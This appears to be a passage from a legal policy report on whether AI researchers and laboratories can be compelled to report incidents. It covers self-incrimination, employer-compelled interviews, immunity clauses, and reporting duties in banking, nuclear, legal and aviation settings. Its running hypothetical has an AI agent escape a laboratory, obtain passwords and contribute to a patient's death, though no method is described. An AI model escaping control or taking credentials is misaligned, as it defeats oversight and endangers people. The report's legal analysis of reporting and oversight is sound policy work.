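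Environmental law is harsher because ordinary negligence can be a crime under the Clean Water Act. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld a railroad supervisor's conviction for an oil spill in Alaska that occurred when a worker's backhoe broke a pipeline. No AI law described so far has an equivalent offense.

The more realistic danger comes from what the researcher does afterwards. Lying to a federal agent is a felony even when the speaker is not under oath, and destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. California has its own offenses for false public filings and destruction of evidence. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing a federal inquiry and concealing a felony because he had hidden a 2016 theft of user data from the Federal Trade Commission. He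 was not prosecuted for failing to prevent the theft. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2025.

Even lying to the company's own lawyers carries some risk of prosecution. In the early 2000s, prosecutors charged executives of the software company Computer Associates with obstruction for lying to its outside lawyers, who passed the lies to the government. *Fischer v. United States* (2024) has since narrowed the obstruction statute, and it is unclear how much of this theory survives.

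### The company's records and the researcher's memory

A company cannot use the Fifth Amendment to withhold incriminating records. The Supreme Court established this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), when a corporate officer who already had personal immunity tried to claim the privilege on his company's behalf. Five years later, it held that a company's president could not withhold the company's books to protect himself. The same rule covers unions and partnerships, and lower courts have applied it to limited liability companies, as described in a Justice Department (2019) brief. AI developers therefore cannot avoid the rule by choosing one of these legal forms.

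In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this "collective entity" rule even to a man who effectively ran his companies alone. A grand jury had demanded records from Randy Braswell, the president of two small companies. Braswell claimed the privilege only for the act of producing the records, not for their contents. He argued that by producing them he would be admitting that they existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. Five justices ruled against him, reasoning that a custodian who delivers company records acts for the company, so the delivery is the company's act.

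As a condition, the Court barred prosecutors from telling a jury that Braswell personally had delivered the documents, though the jury could infer from his position that he knew what was in them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, objected that a person should not lose a constitutional right because their employer never had it. Prosecutors could instead have granted Braswell immunity for the act of delivery alone, but the majority worried that they would then bear a heavy burden of proving that the rest of their evidence came from elsewhere.

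The rule hurts the researcher, because much of the evidence of the mistake will be in the company's files. If a grand jury demands the test environment's settings, the team's messages and the record of who changed which code, the researcher must help the company produce them. The rule does not cover a private diary, which the researcher keeps in a personal capacity. The diary's contents have no protection if the researcher wrote it voluntarily, but the researcher may sometimes refuse to produce it on the ground, unavailable to Braswell, that handing it over would itself be incriminating testimony.

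Former staff may have more room to refuse. *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025) describes a split among the appeals courts over whether the rule still binds people who have left. The Second Circuit lets them claim the right, reasoning that they no longer hold the records on the company's behalf.

What the researcher remembers has much stronger protection. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official said he did not have the union's books and refused to tell a grand jury where they were. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt citation because a custodian's duty to produce records does not include a duty to condemn himself "by his own oral testimony". A grand jury can therefore obtain the laboratory's logs from the researcher, but unless the government grants immunity, it cannot make the researcher give an incriminating explanation of them.

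### When the law can demand a report from an individual

The right not to incriminate oneself does not excuse people from every report that might incriminate them. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the government demanded the sales records that wartime price controls required a produce wholesaler to keep, then used them to prosecute him for breaking those controls. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because the Fifth Amendment did not protect records that the law required him to keep for a valid regulatory purpose. The price-control statute gave immunity to people who surrendered their privilege against self-incrimination, but the Court held that he did not qualify because he had no privilege in these records.

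Twenty years later, *Grosso v. United States* (1968) set out the three premises of this "required records" doctrine:

- The government's purpose must be essentially regulatory.
- The records must be of a kind that the regulated person customarily keeps.
- The records must have "public aspects" that make them comparable to public documents.

Grosso, a gambler, owed a federal tax on bets. To pay it, he had to file a monthly form that only people in the gambling business used. Gambling was a crime almost everywhere, and tax officials were willing to pass the information to prosecutors. The Court held that Grosso could not be punished for failing to pay, because the law was aimed at people "inherently suspect of criminal activities" and the information was not meaningfully public. It reached the same result on a related gambling tax in *Marchetti v. United States*, decided the same day.

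An AI incident log would probably satisfy all three premises if a law required developers to keep one. Building AI models is lawful, a developer would normally log failures anyway, and the log would exist partly for a regulator to inspect. But the doctrine adds little when the records belong to a company, which has no privilege anyway. It matters more to a self-employed contractor, such as someone a laboratory hires to attack its models to find weaknesses. Contractors own their records and can sometimes refuse to produce them, but they probably could not refuse if the law required them to keep the records. According to the Justice Department's *Appeal Brief* in an odometer-tampering case, six appeals courts apply the doctrine even when handing over the records would itself be incriminating.

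Unlike *Shapiro*, which concerns existing records, *California v. Byers* (1971) concerns a new report. California required drivers who damaged property in an accident to stop and give their name and address. Byers caused an accident by overtaking unlawfully and allegedly did not stop. He argued that stopping would have incriminated him. The California Supreme Court agreed that the risk of incrimination was real. It kept the statute in force by barring prosecutors from using what drivers disclosed, but thought it unfair to punish Byers, who could not have known about this new protection.

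The U.S. Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that the protection was unnecessary. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for four of the five, emphasized that the statute applied to all drivers, that driving was lawful and that most accidents led to no criminal charge. He also doubted that giving a name and address was testimonial. Justice John Marshall Harlan supplied the fifth vote for different reasons. He accepted that Byers had faced a real risk of incriminating himself, but thought that the state needed drivers to report themselves, had a noncriminal purpose and asked for very little. He feared that if every such report came with immunity, the state would have to give up many prosecutions of dangerous drivers.

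*Byers* suggests that a legislature could require the researcher to report an incident and give their name. AI researchers are a much smaller group than California's drivers, but they are not inherently suspect. The case gives much less support to a law requiring the researcher to personally explain the cause. Burger noted that a driver who had stopped and identified himself might be able to decline to say anything more, and Harlan's vote depended on how little the statute required. If a U.S. law required individuals to provide the kind of root cause analysis that the EU's Code of Practice requires from companies, it would compel them to disclose the incriminating part. A plan to share the reports with prosecutors would further weaken the government's position, as it did in *Grosso*.

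### Answer or lose your job

In practice, the researcher's employer, not a court, will ask for the explanation, under threat of dismissal. The law on such threats began with *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), in which state investigators questioned police officers about the fixing of traffic tickets. The officers could refuse to incriminate themselves, but would then lose their jobs under a state statute. They answered, and prosecutors used their answers to convict them. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions, calling the officers' position "a choice between the rock and the whirlpool" and their statements coerced.

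The following year, in *Gardner v. Broderick*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could not dismiss a policeman for refusing to sign away his immunity. It also ruled for city sanitation workers in a companion case, but indicated that a public employer could dismiss staff who refused to account for their official duties, as long as the employer did not also demand that they give up their constitutional protection.

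The employer's threat is enough to trigger this protection. Employees do not need a formal promise, and they do not have to claim the protection before they answer. But the rule applies to public employers, and the frontier developers are private companies, so their staff benefit only if a court attributes the employer's threat to the government. Courts decide this much as they apply the state-agent test for searches, except that they look for official involvement in the threat and the questioning.

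*Gilman v. Marsh & McLennan Companies* (2016), a Second Circuit decision, illustrates the usual outcome when a private employer compels statements. The New York Attorney General was investigating Marsh, an insurance broker, for conduct in which two of its employees, Gilman and McNenney, were suspects. Facing a possible indictment, Marsh told them to be interviewed or lose their jobs. They refused, Marsh dismissed them, and they sued for lost employment benefits. JD Supra's *Cooperate or Terminate* quotes the court as acknowledging that Marsh had put them in the "tough position of choosing between employment and incrimination". But the court ruled for Marsh, finding no evidence that the Attorney General had forced it to demand the interviews or directed how it did so. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Reaffirms the Right of a Corporation to Impose Consequences* notes that the Constitution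 protects public employees from having to make this choice.

Under SB 53 the researcher would almost certainly be in Gilman's position. The statute requires the developer to report but does not specify whom to interview, what to ask or how to treat someone who refuses. The company can generally dismiss a researcher who refuses to talk, and prosecutors can use any statement the researcher does make if they can obtain it.

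The result changes when officials put enough pressure on the company. *United States v. Stein* (2008) arose from the prosecution of staff at the accounting firm KPMG over tax shelters. Under Justice Department policy at the time, prosecutors deciding whether to indict a firm considered whether it was paying the legal fees of employees under suspicion. KPMG feared that an indictment would destroy it, so it limited these payments and then stopped them for staff who were indicted. The Second Circuit attributed this decision to the government and upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 defendants. The ruling rested on the right to a lawyer, but the opinion also recognized that *Garrity* can apply to a private employer whose conduct is "fairly attributable" to the government.

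### Connolly and the outsourced investigation

In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied that idea to a corporate investigation. The case arose from the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks helped set by submitting estimates of their borrowing costs. In April 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked Deutsche Bank to "voluntarily" have outside lawyers conduct a full review and report the results as it went along. A partner at Paul Weiss, the law firm the bank hired, later testified that the bank could choose only its level of cooperation.

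The investigation lasted nearly five years and involved almost 200 interviews of more than 50 employees, along with some 230 phone calls and 30 meetings with officials. Officials told the lawyers to interview certain staff again, and the colleagues they dealt with, in person and before Thanksgiving. The bank identified the trader Gavin Black as one of these colleagues. He sat for at least three interviews without a lawyer of his own, and the Paul Weiss partner testified that anyone who refused would have had to "find new employment, basically". In 2014 the bank asked the government's permission before interviewing Black again. An official told one of the bank's lawyers to question another employee as a prosecutor would.

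Chief Judge Colleen McMahon found that the government had compelled Black's interviews. She rejected the argument that the bank had merely pursued its own interests, because a bank facing ruin had every reason to do what officials wanted. She contrasted the case with earlier cases in which securities regulators had asked their own questions, and with *Gilman*, in which officials had not directed the interviews. The government declined to produce evidence that it had run a parallel investigation.

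That refusal is one reason to be careful with the case. McMahon also made her finding only for the purposes of Black's motion, on an incomplete record and without a full hearing, and other courts need not follow her. NYU's *U.S. v. Connolly* (2019) highlights her point that the investigation was not "internal" by any standard she knew, which suggests how unusual the facts were. Lawyers wondered at the time whether other courts would follow her and make it harder for companies to cooperate with investigators. Selendy Gay's *Outsourcing Ruling 5 Years On* (2024) judged the decision to be a warning rather than a turning point.

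An ordinary AI incident report would not resemble the Deutsche Bank investigation. A short statement to Cal OES within 15 days does not involve weekly calls or a list of people to question, and a $1 million penalty would not ruin a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An official investigation after a serious incident might resemble it more, particularly if a regulator named engineers for the company to interview. LawAI's proposal to let Cal OES direct a developer's investigation would raise the same argument. Governor Newsom's proposed power to order the emergency shutdown of a model might also raise it, because a company that could lose its main product has good reason to accept an official's suggestions.

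### Why Black gained so little

Winning the *Garrity* argument gave Black use immunity. In the leading case, *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can compel testimony if it promises not to use the testimony, or evidence derived from it, to prosecute the witness. The government may still prosecute the witness, but it must prove that its evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the compelled testimony.

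McMahon concluded that they had done so. Black had denied wrongdoing in his interviews, which gave prosecutors little to use. They had planned to have the Paul Weiss partner tell the jury about his denials, but dropped that witness at the last moment. The rest of the case came from the bank's documents and three cooperating witnesses, and a special agent's grand jury testimony could all be traced to sources other than Black. Black argued that his interviews had taught the bank's lawyers how LIBOR worked. McMahon thought this was at most a "tangential" use, which Second Circuit precedent allows, and that any error was harmless. She refused to throw out his conviction.

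Black was eventually acquitted for an unrelated reason. In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), the Second Circuit reversed his conviction and that of his colleague Matthew Connolly because the government had not proved that the bank's submissions were false. The court directed the entry of judgments of acquittal (Law Journal Newsletters, 2022).

In *United States v. Allen* (2017), by contrast, compelled statements ended a prosecution. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had compelled two Rabobank traders, Allen and Conti, to answer questions about LIBOR. Their former colleague Paul Robson read the transcripts and then became a cooperating witness for the Americans. An FBI agent told a grand jury some of what Robson had learned from the transcripts. The Second Circuit held that U.S. prosecutors could not use testimony that a foreign government had compelled, and it dismissed the indictment.

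The researcher's case would probably look more like Black's. Developers keep extensive records, so prosecutors could establish from the logs and code history alone which setting the researcher changed and when. The researcher's own account would matter most on whether they had noticed the agent's behavior and done nothing, because that might separate a crime from an accident. The logs may not show this, and the researcher may be the only person who knows, but immunity could keep their admission out of court.

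Under *Allen*, an agency that compels an incriminating account and then circulates it to other witnesses may make it impossible to prosecute the researcher who gave it. Officials who want to keep prosecution possible need to secure the independent evidence before they read the account.

### Immunity in the spill-reporting statutes

Two federal environmental statutes put this kind of protection into the reporting duty itself. Section 103(b)(3) of CERCLA, the 1980 hazardous waste law, requires a person "in charge" of a facility that releases more than a set amount of a hazardous substance to notify the government immediately or face up to three years in prison. Section 311(b)(5) of the Clean Water Act imposes a similar duty for spills of oil and hazardous substances into water, with a maximum sentence of five years.

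Each statute limits what prosecutors can do with the notification, but the limits differ:

| | CERCLA, section 103(b) | Clean Water Act, section 311(b)(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the clause protects | "Any such person", which can include a company | Natural persons only |
| The notification itself | Prosecutors cannot use it | Prosecutors cannot use it |
| Evidence that the notification leads to | Prosecutors cannot use it | The clause does not mention it |
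| Exception | Perjury and false statements | Perjury and false statements |

The Clean Water Act once barred prosecutors from using evidence derived from a spill notice, and it protected companies as well as individuals. Congress removed both protections in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill. An individual could still argue that the Fifth Amendment protects derived evidence, but a court might hold, citing *Byers*, that a short spill notice needs no immunity at all.

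Congress had reason to include these immunity clauses because the duty to report a spill can fall on an individual, under threat of prison. In *United States v. Carr* (1989), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a maintenance foreman at an army base who had failed to report waste paint that he had ordered workers to dump in a pond. SB 53 places its duty on companies, which have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so the legislature could leave out an immunity clause without constitutional difficulty. Such a clause could still be good policy, because researchers would have less reason to hold back if the law barred prosecutors from using their accounts against them. California already restricts the use of the reports that drivers must file after accidents involving injury or death.

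Immunity of this kind does not cover lies. McMahon noted in *Connolly* that the government's remedy for a false statement made under immunity is to prosecute the person who made it, and other courts have said the same of obstruction. Even under the most generous clause, the researcher's most realistic criminal exposure therefore remains unless they tell the truth.

### The right to silence in Europe

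European law also gives companies less protection against self-incrimination than people, but it gives them some. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission had demanded information from a French chemical company during a cartel investigation. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help prove that it broke the law. But the Commission may not force the company to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove.

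The EU AI Act allows the Commission to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and to fine those that refuse. If *Orkem* applies, the laboratory would have to say when the agent escaped and which safeguards were in place. It could probably refuse to answer whether it had breached its duty to reduce systemic risk. A root cause analysis would fall somewhere in between, since an honest explanation of why the agent escaped can come close to admitting a breach.

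Individuals have a fuller right against self-incrimination. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, had an unfair trial because prosecutors used answers he had been compelled to give. Government inspectors had questioned him about a takeover, and he could have been imprisoned for two years for refusing to answer. Prosecutors later read the transcripts to the jury over three days. The protection did not extend to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. Parliament responded in 1999 by restricting the use of compelled answers in criminal trials. An English regulator may sometimes force a person to talk, but prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against that person.

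In *DB v. Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice went further, holding that a regulator may not punish an individual for withholding answers that could establish their liability for a crime, or for an offense whose administrative penalty is criminal in nature. Italy's financial regulator, Consob, had penalized an individual, DB, for insider dealing and fined him another €50,000 for declining to answer its questions. The court declined to apply the *Orkem* rule for companies to him. He could not, however, refuse to attend the hearing or use delaying tactics.

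This is broader than the American right in that a large administrative fine on the researcher could count as criminal in Europe, whereas an American court would usually follow *Ward* and treat it as civil. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on providers, so the researcher would be more likely to need the right in a national investigation into the patient's death. In both *Saunders* and *DB*, public officials asked the questions, so neither ruling settles what happens when a private laboratory tells its researcher to answer or leave.

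## Individual reporting duties in the regulated professions

A legislature that wanted AI engineers to report incidents personally could model the duty on existing laws, which specify what teachers, bankers, nuclear executives and lawyers must report, to whom and how quickly. The table compares five of these laws.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty for an individual |
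|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's child-abuse reporting act | Workers on a statutory list | By telephone at once, in writing within 36 hours | Police or county welfare agency | Six months in jail, or a year if the child dies or is gravely hurt |
| U.S. Bank Secrecy Act | The bank | 30 days from detection, or 60 if there is no suspect | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury | Five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases |
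| UK Proceeds of Crime Act, section 330 | Anyone working in a regulated business | As soon as practicable | The employer's nominated officer or the National Crime Agency | Five years in prison |
| U.S. nuclear rule, 10 CFR Part 21 | A director or "responsible officer" | Two days after learning of the defect, in writing within 30 days | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Criminal penalties for a willful violation, otherwise a civil penalty |
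| U.S. securities rule, Part 205 | Lawyers who practice before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | "Forthwith" | The client company's chief legal officer, then its board | Civil penalty, or a ban from practice before the SEC |

### Teachers and doctors

All fifty states require certain people, most often teachers, social workers and medical professionals, to report suspected child abuse that they notice at work, according to the question presented in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Clark* (2014). In California, the duty begins when a listed worker knows or reasonably suspects, in the course of the job, that someone has abused or neglected a child. The duty belongs to the individual worker, so a teacher who tells only the principal has not met it. California law gives reporters immunity from civil and criminal liability for required reports and generally keeps their names confidential.

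The act allows few exceptions for professional secrecy. A doctor or psychotherapist cannot refuse to report on the ground that the patient spoke in confidence. Clergy may keep secret what they hear in confession, and lawyers are not on the list of reporters.

Defendants have argued that a legal duty to report makes the reporter an agent of the police. In March 2010, Ramona Whitley, a preschool teacher in Cleveland, noticed marks on a three-year-old boy's face. When the teachers asked who had done it, he named "Dee", the nickname of his mother's boyfriend, Darius Clark, and Whitley called a child abuse hotline. The trial judge ruled that the boy could not testify but let the jury hear what he had told his teachers, and Clark was sentenced to 28 years in prison. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the conviction could not stand. It held that the reporting law had made the teachers agents of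 the state, and that using the boy's words without letting Clark cross-examine him violated the Sixth Amendment.

All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with that result in 2015, as the opinions on FindLaw show. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six of them, found that the main purpose of the conversation was to learn whether it was safe to send the boy home. The teachers would have asked the same questions even if no law had required them to report. He concluded that a reporting duty alone could not turn those questions into police work, even though they were likely to lead to a prosecution.

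Justice Antonin Scalia noted that the Court had left open whether a reporting law can make a private person a state actor under the Sixth Amendment, but Justice Clarence Thomas thought it had decided that Ohio's mandated reporters were not agents of law enforcement.

The reporters lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001). Staff at a public hospital in South Carolina had begun testing some pregnant patients for cocaine and referring those who tested positive to counseling, but cocaine use did not fall. A nurse then heard on the news that police in another city were arresting pregnant users. The hospital's lawyer offered to help the local prosecutor, who set up a task force with the police. Its 12-page policy required staff to keep a chain of custody for urine samples and listed the charges a woman could face at each stage of pregnancy. Police and prosecutors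 decided who would receive the test results and regularly attended the hospital substance abuse team's meetings.

Ten women whom the police had arrested sued. The Court held that testing patients without their consent to obtain evidence for the police was an unreasonable search, even if the ultimate aim was kind. It sent the case back to decide whether the women had consented, and the lower courts found no effective consent, according to LSU Law Center's *Supreme Court Reviews Drug Testing of Pregnant Women*. The majority distinguished this testing from cases in which doctors come across reportable information during ordinary treatment. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed only with the result, added that the decision cast no doubt on child-abuse reporting laws, even where an arrest was likely to follow.

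*Clark* and *Ferguson* concern different constitutional rights, but their facts are useful to compare. The nurses in *Ferguson* worked for the state, so the Court did not have to decide whether a reporting duty had made them its agents. In *Clark*, teachers saw a child's injury, asked about it for the child's sake and then made the call that the law required. In *Ferguson*, officials helped design the tests in advance, and nurses collected samples in a form that prosecutors could use.

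An engineer who asks a colleague which passwords an escaped AI agent has obtained, in order to shut it out, is in much the same position as Whitley. No emergency justifies an interview three weeks later, when the agent is offline and a regulator is asking questions. Notes from that interview would be more like the reports in *Cameron*, which the First Circuit treated as a substitute for a witness's trial testimony.

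### Bank staff

Banks send the Treasury suspicious activity reports (SARs) about possible crimes. Under 31 U.S.C. § 5318(g), the Treasury can demand these reports from a bank and from any of its directors, officers, employees or agents. The Treasury has not used the power over individuals, and its rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, puts the duty to file on the bank alone. The bank must report transactions of at least $5,000 that it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect involve criminal money, evade the reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose.

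Counsel Stack's *Civil penalties* shows that officers and employees who willfully break the rules still face penalties, and a convicted employee may also have to repay a bonus to the bank. Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about a suspicious activity report (SAR) or reveal that it exists, and a bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN.

In return, the statute protects the bank and its staff from private lawsuits over a report, though not from action by the government. In *AER Advisors, Inc. v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2019), two investors, William and Peter Deutsch, alleged that Fidelity had lent out their shares in a Chinese company without telling them and had then reported them for manipulating the price, to hide its own misconduct. The SEC and state agencies investigated and took no action, but Peter Deutsch had spent hundreds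 of thousands of dollars defending himself. The First Circuit assumed the allegations were true and still upheld the dismissal of the suit, leaving criminal law to deter false reports. The Eleventh Circuit had earlier limited this protection to banks that act in good faith.

The secrecy rule for suspicious activity reports (SARs) does not cover the facts behind a report, and customers who sue a bank often want the records that contain them. In *Cotton v. PrivateBank and Trust Co* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let a litigant obtain ordinary business records, such as records of wire transfers and deposits, even if the bank had attached them to a SAR. Drafts of a SAR and other papers about it stayed secret because they would reveal whether the bank had prepared one. From a single page of handwritten notes, the bank had to hand over anything written at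 the time of the transactions, but not notes made to investigate or draft a possible SAR.

In *In re JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.* (1st Cir. 2015), the plaintiffs in a proposed class action accused the bank of failing to stop a customer's Ponzi scheme. They wanted to use 55 pages that the bank said it had prepared to decide whether it had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The court asked whether the documents suggested, directly or indirectly, that the bank did or did not file a SAR. It refused to protect any of the pages, most of which merely listed and described transactions. Presnell on Privileges' *SAR Privilege Restricts Banking Expert's Testimony, Requires Explanatory Jury Instruction* (2025) describes a more recent decision that applied this test and recognized that it does not protect every document underlying a SAR.

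Other courts have kept more material secret. In a 2011 Illinois case summarized by the law firm Severson & Werson, the court protected the internal "incident reports" that a bank's training manuals required staff to write for management. A Washington State appeals court went further and protected a bank's monitoring systems and the names of its investigators, according to Subject to Inquiry's *How Far Does the SAR Privilege Extend* (2014). According to the judge in Counsel Stack's *Camenisch v. Umpqua Bank*, the First Circuit was at that time the only federal appeals court to have examined the question in detail.

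*First American Title Insurance Company v. Westbury Bank* (Justia) describes one approach, which is to ask why someone created the record. Under it, a litigant could obtain most of an AI laboratory's records of an incident, because engineers keep logs and review failures to fix their systems, whether or not a law requires a report. Drafts of the report and emails about whether to file it are closer to what a bank may withhold. But a bank can withhold such documents only because of the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, and an AI developer would need a similar law.

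### Employees under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act

The British equivalent does bind individuals. Under *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002), a person commits a crime by failing to report when they know or suspect that someone else is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to. The duty applies only if the information came to them through work in the "regulated sector", which includes banks, accountants, estate agents and some legal work, and if they can help identify the launderer or locate the money.

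The official commentary on the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* describes the "reasonable grounds" standard as a negligence test, so an employee can commit the offense without suspecting anything. The act makes an exception for an employee who suspected nothing because the employer had not provided the required training. Prosecutors have seldom brought these cases, but Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) reported new guidance that let them charge someone without enough evidence to prove that any money laundering took place.

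An English bank clerk, unlike a Californian teacher, can discharge the duty by telling the nominated officer, a colleague appointed by the employer to receive such reports. The officer then has their own duty, and a separate offense covers their failure to disclose. Under the act, a proper report does not breach any restriction on disclosing information, including a duty of confidence to the customer.

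Lawyers need not report what they learn in "privileged circumstances", broadly while advising a client or in connection with legal proceedings, unless someone gave them the information to further a crime. The exception also covers accountants, auditors and tax advisers, but only if they belong to a professional body that tests its entrants, sets ethical standards and punishes members who breach them. People who assist any of these advisers are covered only if they are the adviser's employees or partners.

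### Directors and officers in the nuclear industry

Part 21 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, which covers companies that build, run or supply nuclear facilities, assigns the final step of reporting to a named senior person. When staff find that a safety-related part departs from its specification, the company normally has 60 days from "discovery" to decide whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, the company must tell a director or responsible officer (someone with executive authority over the work) within five working days. That person then has two days to notify the commission, unless they know it has already received a written report.

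Unlike SB 53, the rule defines "discovery". The 60 days start when someone completes the document that first identifies the problem. This sets a clear starting date, but it also gives more time to a company that is slow to write things down.

A director or officer faces a civil penalty only for "knowingly and consciously" failing to notify the commission, and criminal prosecution only for a willful violation. Both standards make liability much harder to establish than the British negligence test does. Part 21 provides no immunity for the report and no exception for privileged information. Other staff have no duty to notify the commission under this rule, but they may report to it directly, and a separate statute protects them from retaliation. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, so these details may change.

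### Lawyers

Lawyers are the hardest people to fit into a reporting system because their clients confide in them expecting confidentiality. The SEC avoided most of this conflict in Part 205, which it adopted after the collapse of the energy company Enron, by keeping the report inside the client company. A lawyer who represents a public company before the SEC and finds evidence of a material violation, such as securities fraud, must tell the company's chief legal officer. If the officer does not respond adequately, the lawyer must go to the board or its audit committee.

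A lawyer who reports misconduct to the company's directors does not breach confidentiality, because the company is the client. The SEC's rule permits but does not require the lawyer to inform the agency as well in some circumstances, mainly to prevent or repair serious financial harm. The SEC also proposed requiring lawyers to resign and notify it if their clients ignored them, but it never adopted the proposal, which the legal profession strongly opposed. A lawyer at a publicly traded AI developer could have to report internally if executives hid a serious incident from investors.

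In *Bowman v. Fels* (2005), the English Court of Appeal protected lawyers by reading a criminal statute narrowly. A woman was suing her former partner for a share of a house, and her solicitors came to suspect that he had put the cost of work on the house through his business's books and tax returns. Section 328 of the Proceeds of Crime Act makes it a crime to take part in an arrangement that helps someone keep criminal property. The solicitors feared that continuing the lawsuit might break this law, so they reported him to the authorities. The report threatened to delay the trial. The court held that section 328 did not cover the ordinary conduct of litigation, and that Parliament would have needed much clearer words to override legal professional privilege.

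French lawyers must report some suspicions, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld this duty in *Michaud v. France* (2012). Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, argued that the duty violated his right to respect for private life and correspondence. The court agreed that it interfered with that right but considered the interference proportionate, for two reasons. The duty applied when lawyers helped with financial or property deals, not when they defended clients in court. And lawyers sent their reports to the president of their bar, who passed them to the government only if the legal conditions were met.

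Ten years later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the Flemish bar associations in a case about an EU directive that made advisers report certain cross-border tax schemes. Lawyers could claim an exemption, but had to notify any other advisers involved of their own duty to report. The court struck down this notification duty as it applied to lawyers, because notifying the other advisers revealed that the client had consulted a lawyer, and who the lawyer was. The duty was also unnecessary, since the other advisers already had to report. In 2024 the court refused to extend this protection to other tax advisers, even where national law lets them claim professional secrecy.

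### Would a personal duty fit AI engineers?

Engineers at AI laboratories need no license, and software engineering has moved little toward requiring one. In the United States, 81 candidates took the national licensing examination for software engineers over five sittings before its administrators discontinued it in 2019. But a legislature can impose a reporting duty on workers who need no license. California's child-abuse reporting act requires commercial computer technicians, who are paid to repair or service computers, to report abuse images they come across. They may report through a colleague designated by their employer, as English bank clerks may.

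A license helps the state in two ways. It gives regulators a punishment short of prosecution, and it ensures that people know their duties. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that the Constitution sometimes requires such knowledge before a person can be punished. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), it overturned the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because nothing showed that she knew, or was likely to know, that she had to. A statute that punished engineers for staying silent would probably need to require employers to train or notify them. Lawmakers could build on SB 53, which already requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights.

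AI engineers' lack of a professional body is harder to fix. A French lawyer can report a suspicion to the president of the bar, who does not work for the client, whereas an AI engineer could report one only to a manager or nominated officer paid by the company under suspicion. A legislature could instead require engineers to report directly to the regulator, as teachers must report to the authorities, but the regulator would then receive many suspicions that a knowledgeable colleague could have ruled out.

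Engineers have less reason than lawyers to be exempt. They owe confidentiality to their employer, usually by contract, and no established professional duty requires them to protect the public against the employer's interests. A reporting statute could override the contract, as the Bank Secrecy Act's safe harbor and the British act both do. An engineer who helps the company's lawyers investigate would not fall under an exception like section 330's, because the engineer is employed by the laboratory rather than by the lawyers. In any case, what the engineer saw the model do before speaking to the lawyers did not come from a confidential conversation.

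The definition of what to report would cause more trouble. A teacher can see a bruise, and a bank can tell whether a transaction reaches $5,000. An engineer applying SB 53's deception category would have to judge catastrophic risk, and under a negligence test could go to prison for misjudging it. Part 21 seems the better model because staff only have to record a fault, the company has time to evaluate it, and an executive has the duty to notify the regulator. It would work only if the company evaluated faults honestly, so engineers would still need the right to approach the regulator themselves.

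Teachers and bank clerks usually report somebody else's wrongdoing, and section 330 applies only to laundering by "another person". An AI engineer might have to report their own mistake, which would make the duty more like those in the spill-reporting laws. A legislature that imposed it on engineers would therefore have good reason to include an immunity clause like the one in CERCLA.

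## Workplaces where every employee must report

Some industries require nearly everyone whose work affects safety to report problems, in the hope of catching them before they cause accidents. No AI law imposes this duty on a whole workplace. Lawmakers might consider a similar duty for AI laboratories, because the first person to see something wrong may be a junior evaluator or a contractor.

### How a report travels in European aviation

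The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires certain aviation workers to report "occurrences", meaning events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. These workers include pilots, air traffic controllers, people who design, build or maintain aircraft, and ground crew who fuel, load, de-ice or tow them. Contractors in these jobs have the same duty as employees. Other staff, such as an airline's accountants, can report voluntarily.

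Suppose a ground worker realizes after takeoff that he entered the wrong weight on an aircraft's loadsheet. His report passes through several hands:

1. The worker has 72 hours from becoming aware of the occurrence to report it, normally through his employer's reporting system.
2. The employer appoints one or more people to handle reports independently. Other staff may see his name only where an investigation makes that absolutely necessary.
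3. The employer has 72 hours from becoming aware of the occurrence to send the details to the national authority, or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) if EASA certified the company.
4. If the employer's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days of the worker's report and, in principle, final results within three months.
5. The authority records the occurrence without any personal details and shares it with other European regulators through a central database.

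The authority may therefore receive its first notice six days after the worker noticed his mistake.

Workers do not have to look for problems to report. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC and GM for Occurrence Reporting* (2021), which reproduces the European Commission's guidance, explains that a person is "aware" of an occurrence only if directly involved in it. A pilot who hears about another crew's near miss over the radio may report it but is not required to. The duty also excludes data that machines collect automatically, such as an airline's routine flight-data monitoring.

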